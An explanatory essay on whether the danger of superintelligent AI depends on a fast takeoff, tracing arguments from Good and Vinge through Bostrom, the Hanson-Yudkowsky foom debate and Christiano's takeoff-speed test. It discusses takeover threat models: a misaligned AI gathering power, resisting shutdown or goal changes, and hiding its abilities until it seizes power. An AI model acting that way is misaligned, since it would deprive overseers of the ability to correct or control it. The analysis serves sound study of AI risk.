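# Does the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI depend on a fast takeoff?

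## The argument that superintelligence would be hard to control, and where speed enters it

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work, from physics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built one, but for more than seventy years mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether people could control such a system, and many have concluded that they probably could not. Their arguments have usually relied on the claim that an AI good enough at designing AI would improve itself so quickly that it would go from ordinary competence to overwhelming superiority before anyone could react.

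Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Control includes alignment and any means people have of stopping, correcting or confining an AI whose aims turn out wrong. The control argument is that a superintelligence would probably act against human interests, and that nobody could then stop or correct it.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. Progress need not accelerate as a result. If the first generation improves on its predecessor by 10 percent and each later improvement is half the one before, the total gain stays below 22 percent however many generations follow. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that raises capability enormously in a short time. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, however long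 it lasts. People usually call it hard or fast if it takes days to months, and soft or slow if it takes years or more.

### Good's machine and its proviso

Alan Turing had already linked speed to loss of control in 1951. He guessed that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect the machines to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject; Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, suggested a mechanism in a 1959 lecture. He described a machine that could design a better machine, predicted an "explosion", and said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

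The version of the argument people quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first step is hard to fault because it follows from the definition. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to arrive. The explosion was Good's expectation of what would happen once machines designed their successors.

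Good went on to call the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations of the passage leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. It is an odd safeguard, because asking the machine how to control it helps only if the machine is already disposed to answer truthfully and usefully. Good does not seem to have taken this difficulty as a reason to wait, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

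Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had seen the runaway but not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### The argument in six steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), did the most to turn these remarks into a full argument for expecting catastrophe. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the intelligence explosion about sooner, because he expected it to solve many of the world's greatest ills. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since reversed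 its position. MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Thorstad, a critic of the argument, divides it into three main claims, one about rapid growth and two about goals. Dividing it more finely makes it easier to see what each part contributes.

1. AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, and each improvement makes them better at that work.
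2. The growth that follows is fast, so that a system of roughly human ability becomes superintelligent within a short time.
3. Because growth is fast, one project gains a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough for it to dominate the world if it chooses.
4. Goals are independent of intelligence, so a superintelligence could have almost any aim, including aims that take no account of people.
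5. Most aims make power useful, so a superintelligence with the wrong aim would gather power at human expense.
6. Once such a system holds the advantage, nobody can correct the mistake.

It follows that the makers of the first superintelligence must get its aims right beforehand, or humanity will permanently lose control of its future. People who take the argument seriously differ widely on how likely this loss is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of the arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise reading those arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not to prove that it will happen.

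The orthogonality thesis holds that goals are independent of intelligence. Bostrom argues for it by defining intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. If intelligence is only that, it does not determine the end. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this for intelligence in the narrow sense. They object that only a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, would threaten humanity, and that a system with that ability would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history endangered multitudes without reflecting on their goals in this way. Some people who doubt the wider argument accept the modest core of the thesis. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the wording too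 full of jargon to judge.

Orthogonality shows only that bad aims are possible. The evidence that they are likely comes from how developers make AI systems, particularly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it according to a reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In one experiment, designers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered the boat in circles to collect points without finishing the race. The reward was a bad description of what the designers wanted. In another, a system trained to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields. This behaviour suited the training environment, but the system continued it in a new environment without monsters, where collecting shields was a waste of effort. Neither system could hurt anybody. The worry is that a far more capable system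 might have similar faults that its developers discover only after they have put it to use.

The premise that power is useful for most goals is called the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems, for example, would benefit from staying switched on and from having money, which pays for research assistants and computing equipment. The standard illustration is a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips. It could turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips, even though the machine bears them no ill will. MIRI describes a system as having a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does.

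Some of the usual useful subgoals are less secure than others. Bales and colleagues report an objection from the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and so may have reason to avoid making one. If Salib is right, the alignment problem would give a misaligned AI a motive to avoid the self-improvement loop that starts the argument, though a company could still set the AI to the work. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues more broadly that developers can and should build highly capable systems without goals of the relevant sort. MIRI replies that completing long and complicated tasks in a world full of surprises takes the same persistence that makes a system goal-directed.

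Instrumental convergence also supports the last premise, that nobody can correct the mistake. Suppose an AI pursues one goal and its makers want to give it a different one. With the new goal, the AI would stop bringing about the outcome it currently pursues, so a capable enough system would act to prevent the change. It would resist shutdown for the same reason. As MIRI points out, this requires only that the system be highly capable and pursue some goal, not that it have a survival instinct.

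Decisive strategic advantage is the hardest of these ideas to pin down. Readers of Bostrom's book discussed possible historical examples in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answered some years afterwards that an AI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them following the AI's advice. Fox also suggested the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. Another commenter doubted that losing a few cities would have broken the Soviet Union, which had just survived the German invasion. Grace remarked that even if the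 United States could have dominated the world that way, it was already a large fraction of the world. A small group could hardly have done the same. The examples leave open how large the gap must be, but they suggest it has to be very large if the leader starts small.

### Speed, continuity and locality

The phrase "hard takeoff" usually combines three claims: that takeoff is short, that capability jumps rather than climbing smoothly, and that this happens inside one project rather than in many at once. People who argue about hard takeoff are often arguing about different claims.

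Bostrom distinguished three takeoff speeds by duration, which *Superintelligence 6*, another post from Grace's reading group, gives as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A five-year takeoff is moderate on this scale, though most people in the debate would call it slow, and a three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate. According to Thorstad, Bostrom held that a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

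Takeoff speed matters because it affects how much people can do. A slow takeoff gives societies time to adapt as it happens. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's fourth chapter, a fast takeoff leaves no time to adapt or respond, so everything depends on preparations people have already made.

Continuous growth can still be very fast. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, which derives the speed of improvement from the design effort applied and how much that effort achieves, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Growth is smooth until then, but someone who first became alarmed at the thousandfold mark would have about three days left. Intelligence that doubled every two years would also grow smoothly and without limit, but Thorstad notes that it would take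 twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, though most other writers use it more loosely.

A takeoff is called local, or "foom" in the early debates, when one project or system outgrows the rest of the world. A takeoff can be fast without being local. For example, ten companies might hire from one another, read the same papers, buy the same chips and have AI systems of about the same quality. If all ten went from human-level AI to superintelligence within six months, with the leader never more than two weeks ahead of the last, that would be an intelligence explosion, but no company would end up ruling the other nine.

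These distinctions help clarify some disagreements. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates several participants' views, lists the AI researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion with no sudden jump and no single winner. His position is known as "slow takeoff" even though it includes an explosion. The page lists Kokotajlo with scenarios that also lack a sudden jump but in which one project wins. Yudkowsky expects the explosion, the jump and the single winner. What "slow takeoff" means therefore depends on which question a person is answering. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, has objected chiefly to locality, and expects AI to speed up the economy as a whole.

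### What speed does in the argument

Only the second and third of the six premises mention speed, but it supports more of the argument than that. It does four jobs.

The most obvious effect of a fast takeoff is to take away the time to respond. Governments take years to pass laws, and companies, courts and treaty negotiators are seldom much quicker. Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the concern beyond control to the other decisions that advanced AI would force on people, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own newly valuable resources in space. An intelligence explosion would raise these questions much faster than human institutions were built to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

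Engineers, like legislators, learn through trial and error, and a fast takeoff would give them less chance to practise on weaker systems. MIRI argues that many of the alignment problems of a superintelligence do not show up in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers have to solve them on what it calls the "first critical try", with little time to iterate. The most useful systems to study would be those in between, strong enough to show the problems but weak enough for people to survive them. A faster takeoff leaves time to study fewer of these. In Bostrom's 18-month curve, AI goes from twice to a thousand times its starting level in a little over ten months. If a laboratory needed six months to train one generation of AI and examine it properly (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would complete one round in that time, compared with sixty if the takeoff lasted thirty years.

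A fast takeoff also turns a small lead into a dominant one. Suppose one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival will have nearly the same capabilities throughout. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader will finish before the rival begins. Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they took most of the world by surprise. He added that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another commenter, Diego Caleiro, thought this standard too demanding, since a project might need to outmatch only a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or might steal what it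 could not produce. On either view the gap is several orders of magnitude, and if a team took decades to close it, other teams would be advancing too.

Finally, a fast takeoff is supposed to give the system powers far beyond those of any human group. Strictly speaking, this depends on how far growth goes, and a slow process could in principle go just as far. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's version, growth is both fast and far-reaching. It feeds on itself, passes through the human range without stopping, and soon yields what Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers". Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better word than "superintelligence" here, because the argument needs only systems that are extremely good at the various tasks that bring power, and need not assume that intelligence is a single thing.

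As a lower bound for superintelligence, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. In one week they would do close to two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that they would not produce two hundred years of technology in that week, since experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But it expects that such minds would avoid much of the delay by planning more carefully, simulating more and working with very small machines that can run tests quickly. Whether thinking ten thousand times faster would give them anything like a decisive advantage depends on how much of the delay they could avoid.

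The sceptic replies that superintelligence would pose no special problem of control if it arrived without an intelligence explosion. AI systems might help to improve AI systems, but progress towards superintelligence would take decades if each gain were harder to achieve than the last, or if some physical process slowed the work. Institutions would then have time to respond, and engineers could learn from intermediate systems. Rivals would keep pace with the leader, and nobody would face a mind that had suddenly become more powerful than everyone else. The sceptic concludes that superintelligence, if it arrived at all, would be one more dangerous technology, which people could manage as they have managed others.

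Few writers state the inference so plainly. Christiano came close to part of it when he wrote that, without rapid changes, he saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional", but he was discussing the chance that one firm or group would come to dominate, not AI risk in general. Thorstad claims only that doubt about rapid growth weakens Bostrom's case both for a single dominant system and for its extraordinary powers, and leaves those who still expect catastrophe with more to prove. The full inference also assumes that slow growth would remove all four of the effects just described and that nothing else about superintelligence could bring them back.

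## One leading project or growth spread across an economy

The best-known economic objection to the control argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. He expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, and doubted only that one project would account for that growth while everyone else fell behind.

### Vinge's critics in 1998

Hanson was making this argument ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, which was for people who hoped technology would take them beyond ordinary human limits.

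Hanson's own comment made a point familiar to growth economists, that thinking faster or better makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself raise the rate at which output grows afterwards. In the list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he added two periods that fit badly with the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. For most of the last hundred thousand years, progress sped up while human brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster and growth hardly sped up. Hal Finney, a software developer, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that their total power would overtake that of human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was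 not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky had already published a more explicit case. He reasoned that computer speeds double every two years because researchers find ways to double them. If computers as able as people took over the research, they would need two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite.

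Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. He rejected humanity's total brainpower, because the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time. He also doubted that it depended on the number of people working on computer hardware, since he did not think anyone expected twice as many engineers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was only an illustration of positive feedback. He thought reality would be more extreme, because machines would think better as well as faster. He believed that with the computing power of one human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could produce a system with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

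Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on "a few big wins". He thought the record of AI research showed that progress comes from many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. John Clark, another participant, asked what would happen if machines found small insights astronomically faster. Hanson agreed that they would be faster, all else equal, but said the dispute was about how much faster and whether all else would be equal.

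When Vinge, who had done the most to popularize the singularity, ranked the possibilities, he put first a "very hard takeoff" that arose out of finely distributed computer systems. He therefore did not tie a hard takeoff to one machine in one laboratory. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software.

Yudkowsky came much closer to doing so. In a message to the list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he already referred to his description of a "seed AI", which he developed at greater length around 2001. A seed AI is a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. It can start well below human ability, as long as it improves itself well enough to continue without its makers. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the later debate, Yudkowsky's institute was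 still asking for money on its website in 2006 to build a self-improving AI. A small charity could hope to build one only if the right design mattered much more than size or money.

### A firm that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts the two exchanged in late 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan for a company called UberTool. Some tools help improve themselves or one another, as when a lathe makes parts for a better lathe. UberTool would choose a set of such tools and spend millions improving them, with each round of improvements making its staff better at the next. It would keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny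 chance of succeeding. Circles of mutual improvement are common, but he thought that they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

He then described the closest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood early what people would do with it. Even so, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved Engelbart,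 because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should fear that a small team with an AI would take over the world if nobody should have feared that of Engelbart's team.

Engelbart is only one case, and teams run out of money for many reasons. More generally, Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning one round helps a firm win the next. It tends to narrow if firms copy one another, buy from one another and build to the same standards. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry produced less unequal results, which Hanson thought was mainly because information leaked much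 more easily by then.

Hanson still expected rapid change. He saw the past as long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. Another jump seemed due within a century or so. The transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. At one doubling a month, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson put the chance that this pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half. But he gave less than a 1 percent chance to the event Yudkowsky feared, in which a single hand-coded AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put that chance at over 10 percent.

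A hypothetical example shows why the two forecasts differ so much. Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the productive capacity of the rest of the world and doubles its own capacity every four weeks, regardless of how many of its methods leak out. If the rest of the world doubles its capacity once a year, the project overtakes everyone else combined in a little over a year. If enough methods leak for the rest of the world to double every five weeks, overtaking takes about five years. If all of them leak and the rest of the world grows as fast as the project, the project never overtakes it.

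### Yudkowsky's break with past growth

Yudkowsky thought growth curves were the wrong evidence, because human brains of the same design and speed had produced all the recent ones. If engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the old curve looked like. He admitted that his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions like this one.

Yudkowsky's alternative began with optimization, by which he meant the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost any rearrangement of a car's atoms produces something that does not drive, so whatever produces working cars is a powerful optimizer. He distinguished an optimizer from what it makes. Natural selection makes cats, but cats do not improve natural selection, and the sciences that human brains produce have not yet redesigned the brain. Occasionally an invention slightly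 improves the process that produced it, as sexual reproduction and writing did, and progress speeds up. The rest of the time, the optimizer works at a constant rate.

An AI that rewrote its own code would remove this separation. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly (dx/dt = k, so x = kt). If speed is proportional to the distance already covered, distance grows exponentially (dx/dt = kx). He expected a self-improving AI either to stay flat, because it was too weak to improve itself much, or to improve explosively, which he called "FOOM". He therefore rejected a single forecast for whatever invention came next. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double every seven years or so, much more slowly than the one-month doubling Hanson forecast.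 He thought a month was far too long for an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and could build its own molecular factories.

His most frequent example was the human species. When people objected that each further gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work, he replied that natural selection had acted on the human line at a roughly constant rate, and that the later steps do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. As a result, no other animal can compete with humans. On this argument, a few deep insights into the design of minds might give an AI a similarly large gain in ability.

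The chimpanzee argument is good evidence that a modest difference in design can have enormous consequences, but weaker evidence about the rest of the scenario. Humans spent most of their existence as scattered foragers, and Hanson attributed their later power largely to sharing. He had already argued in 1998 that general language set people apart because it let them spread innovations to one another.

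Whether there would be a single winner also depended on how easily AIs could share what they gained. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Yudkowsky saw many incompatible AI designs in 2008 and concluded that their descendants could hardly trade what they had learned. Even two AIs built alike might form different concepts of an apple, which would make their knowledge hard to exchange. Improvements would be just as hard to sell to an AI that ran on different code, so the gains from an AI's self-improvement would stay with that AI and compound. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in a wide variety of styles and then converge, as vehicles did after steam cars. Once AI designs converged, parts and improvements would pass easily between them, and he expected the whole economy of AIs and their owners to improve itself together.

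In these posts, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson answered the other's main challenge. Yudkowsky's recursion argument, if it works, shows that growth will speed up for anyone who has a self-improving AI. To argue that only one project would have one, or that its lead would last, he relied on the claim about sharing, which he had drawn largely from an immature field. He also didn't estimate where the threshold between flat and foom lies. Hanson never showed that toolmakers like Engelbart, whose mouse did not make him any cleverer, are a fair guide to a system whose tool is its own mind. When Yudkowsky proposed "recursivity" as the factor missing from Hanson's list, Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it, and that he did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

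### Insights against accumulated knowledge

By the time Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, their dispute had narrowed to what makes a mind powerful. The image of "a brain in a box in a basement" recurred in the debate. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky put the number of insights between existing AI and superhuman AI at about ten, and thought only one or two of them might be really important. He thought people outcompete other animals, which have been competing for millions of years longer, because of the architecture of the human mind. Hanson stressed content, meaning everything people have learned and built into their habits and institutions. He said that if somebody improved the architecture of a group of human beings and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

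Afterwards Hanson wrote that recent AI successes owed little to new architecture. He credited cheaper hardware and the work of patiently combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! Bostrom's book did not change his mind, and he titled his 2014 post about it "I Still Don't Get Foom".

In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had settled the matter. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and in three days it surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. The need for such human content was supposed to hold back rapid gains, he argued, but the program had done better without it. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly without much content.

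Hanson's reply on this point looks stronger with time, though it does not win him the argument. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a much more complicated video game, started from records of human play. Language models are much more general than either system, and developers train them on a large part of everything people have written. But needing all that content is much less of an obstacle than it was supposed to be, because an AI can absorb centuries of writing in a single training run instead of rediscovering what people already know.

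### Christiano's test of doublings

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made the gradualist prediction clearer. He expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows by close to 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. His slow takeoff therefore involves unprecedented growth, followed by even faster growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

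He argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an impressive technology slightly earlier, and that this version is already useful. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it, and should already have sped up the world by the time the better one arrives. The test also bears on whether one project pulls ahead of everyone else. If a basement project suddenly outgrew the world, output would jump without a four-year doubling beforehand. But passing the test would not rule out a single winner, because one company could collect most of the gains while the world economy doubled in four years.

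Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in late 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would reflect the important changes. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, but a dangerous AI could act without their permission. An AI that planned to seize power might also hide its abilities, so growth would look slow until it revealed them. He also thought that progress in AI itself would be discontinuous. He compared it to the first nuclear weapon, which did not follow a series of slightly smaller ones, and to the Wright brothers' airplane, which was not an earlier failed design with a longer wing.

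The Astral Codex Ten account notes that the number of neurons rose about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities could go unrealized for a long time and then arrive all at once. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should pick up easy gains as they appear. The post compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years before hiring a sales department. Yudkowsky granted that a process aimed at general ability would follow a different curve from evolution's, but denied that anyone could infer from this that the curve would be smooth.

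Christiano seems to have made the stronger case in this exchange. The post's author says it convinced him that the chimpanzee example should not count for much. But Christiano's reply covers only gains that developers know how to look for. If a crucial ability appears only when several parts are in place, a company may search hard and still find nothing until it has the last part. Yudkowsky most wanted to discuss recursion, whose returns he had tried to work out in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Christiano accepted that AI improving AI would lead to runaway growth, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the world would see it coming.

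### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) searches the debates of 2008 to 2013 for predictions that later events could test. Two of these concerned rival routes to machine intelligence. Hanson admired Cyc, a database of facts about the world entered by hand. He also thought that emulations, detailed scans of human brains running on computers, were somewhat more likely than hand-coded AI to come first.

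| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a little | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
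| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms, by far | Computing power matters a great deal | Hanson |
| Does accumulated human content matter much? | Little, given the right design | Very much | Unclear |
| How many insights does progress need? | A handful | Many, mostly small | Leans to Hanson, depending on the reading |

The retrospective judges that Hanson did a little better overall. His clearest win is on computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. One commenter on the retrospective calculates that between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44, while the computation used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter thinks even the factor of 44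 overstates general progress in algorithms.

Several readers would answer the sharing questions the other way. They point out that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, and that two finished models cannot simply pool what they know. Others answer that one model can learn from another's output, and that averaging the internal numbers of two models works if both began from the same early training. Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by sharing. Projects share methods freely. Nearly all the leading systems descend from one published design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. This is the converging industry Hanson described. But the sharing mostly happens when people read papers and change jobs. Yudkowsky was describing minds that improve themselves and cannot easily pass the improvements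 on, and there has been little chance to test that.

One commenter's assessment of Yudkowsky and Hanson seems fair. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth in expecting AI sooner and in expecting very general systems, which fit poorly with Hanson's preference for hand-built collections of facts and skills. Hanson was closer on the importance of computing power and investment, and on large projects that sell their products to the world.

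The industry of 2026 mostly fits the second half of that judgement. Several companies compete closely. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) ranked the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first. The work is also being done on a large scale. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on computing (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*).

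This evidence counts more against a small, unknown team taking the world by surprise than against a large, well-known one doing so. Yudkowsky predicted that one project would suddenly pull ahead once its AI could improve itself well enough, and companies could stay close together until then. High costs rule out a small team working in a basement, but they also keep out most of a large company's would-be competitors. Yudkowsky allowed for a version of his scenario in which a large agency had been running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. If AI systems took over most of the research inside a company, fewer people would read the results or take them to a new job. The leaks that have kept the leaders close together might then slow down when Hanson's argument most depends on them.

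### What Hanson concluded about control

Hanson thought that his doubts about local takeoff greatly weakened the case for worrying about AI risk now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* quotes his 2017 remark that foom was, as far as he could tell, "still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now". In his view, one had to believe that a team that began small could quickly become better than everyone else combined, including other teams with AIs, at improving its own abilities or at taking what others had. It was not enough to believe that machines would become much smarter than people, that they would do so soon, or even that a world full of them would grow much faster than today's.

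Without that belief, Hanson argued, a badly controlled AI is mainly a problem for its owner. Firms and governments are already more capable than any individual, and they sometimes escape the control of the people who set them up. The people in charge have reasons to prevent this, and outsiders rely on law and competition to limit the damage. He saw no reason why these arrangements should stop working for AI. He thought people would learn to control such systems much more easily once they had real ones to work with, weak at first and gradually stronger.

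Hanson said that a low probability of foom greatly lowers the value to society of working on AI risk early, though he did not call the work worthless. He still held this view in 2019, when he said in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem, because people would know more later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime. He expected clear signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) was still asking why the work shouldn't wait, and complained that nobody in the conversation seemed to have engaged with him on this for years.

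His inference has two weak points. First, foom is not the only possible reason to start early. Christiano doubts that a local explosion is likely but still considers alignment work urgent. If the work takes decades, or if the signs Hanson was waiting for have already appeared, waiting is a mistake even with a hundred evenly matched competitors. Second, Hanson's case for delay was easier to make when he thought advanced AI might be many decades or even centuries away. Advice to wait for real systems to study no longer supports delay once those systems exist.

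The other weak point is what Hanson counts as failure. He mentioned one further motive for acting early, the wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. Each generation has had to hand over the world to the next, and he expected this to continue, whether the successors were biological or artificial. He considered preventing this a very hard problem and one "not obviously worth solving". Readers of the retrospective disagree about how likely he thinks human extinction is, partly because he does not treat the gradual replacement of humanity by machine descendants as a disaster. Many people who worry about AI do. For them, growth spread across an economy would keep any one party from taking over, but humanity could still lose control in the way they fear.

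## Diminishing returns to self-improvement

Hanson doubted that one project could keep the gains of self-improvement to itself. He also thought that cycles in which improvements lead to further improvements usually stop quickly. If that is true of AI, nobody gets a fast takeoff, however widely projects share what they learn. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. An improved AI is a better researcher, but it may not make faster progress on these harder problems.

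Hardly anyone in the debate denies that improvements get harder to find, but people disagree about how quickly this happens compared with how quickly the researchers get better.

### Recalcitrance and the proportionality thesis

Bostrom put the relationship in a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

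Suppose an AI does its own design work, and an AI twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the AI more intelligent) stays constant, intelligence I grows exponentially (dI/dt = kI), though possibly at a modest rate. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year (dI/dt = k). If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, then dI/dt = kI², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

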